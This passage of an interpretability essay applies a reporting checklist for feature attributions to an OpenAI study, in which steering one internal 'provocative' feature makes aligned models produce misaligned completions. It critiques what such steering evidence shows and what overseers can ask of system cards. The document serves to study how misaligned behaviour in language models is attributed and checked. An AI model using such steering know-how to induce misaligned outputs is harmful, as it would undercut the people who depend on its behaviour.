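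The three levels do not distinguish a restatement from a reason, because showing an effect on the output and showing an effect on the decision both require interventional evidence. The most useful part of the checklist by Joshi and colleagues is the requirement that researchers name the exact quantity they measured and the alternatives they have not ruled out.

Sarpong and Commey propose a more detailed checklist of ten items. It covers the number being explained, how the researcher defined and grouped the features, the baseline, the approximation and its random variation, and known ways the method fails. It also includes a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights to see whether the scores change. They wrote it for attribution to inputs and exclude research on model internals, so it doesn't cover cut-offs or restatements. The table below adds both and applies the extended checklist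 to OpenAI's study.

| What to report | What OpenAI's study gives |
|---|---|
| Outcome and alternative | Misaligned and aligned completions of the same prompt |
| Cut-off and eligible features | Prompt tokens, one middle layer |
| Score and baseline | Gradient estimate of the change in loss; average activation over many prompts |
| Share of the outcome explained | No figure |
| Checks for restatements | Nearest tokens, but no test of choice against wording |
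| Interventions | Steering in both directions, with random features for comparison |
| Other consequences of the intervention | A description of the style of the steered text |
| Stability of the ranking | The same top feature in both case studies, but no figures for resampled pairs |
| Scope | Two behaviours, on prompts that produced both outcomes |

The study does well on the items about its method, and most of its gaps are in the items that separate causes from restatements. One of its headings is "A 'provocative' feature causes both phenomena". The 53% and 40% come from steering aligned models, so they show that the feature can produce these behaviours. The attribution score estimates how much the feature contributed in the misaligned models. It would be more exact to say that amplifying this direction makes aligned models give more answers of both kinds, and that it may affect the choice,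 the wording or both.

An overseer can ask for the same items when a developer's system card or an outside assessor's report says that an internal feature drives a behaviour. If the document includes no cut-off and no test on a second consequence of the decision, the overseer should read the claim only as a claim about how to change the behaviour.
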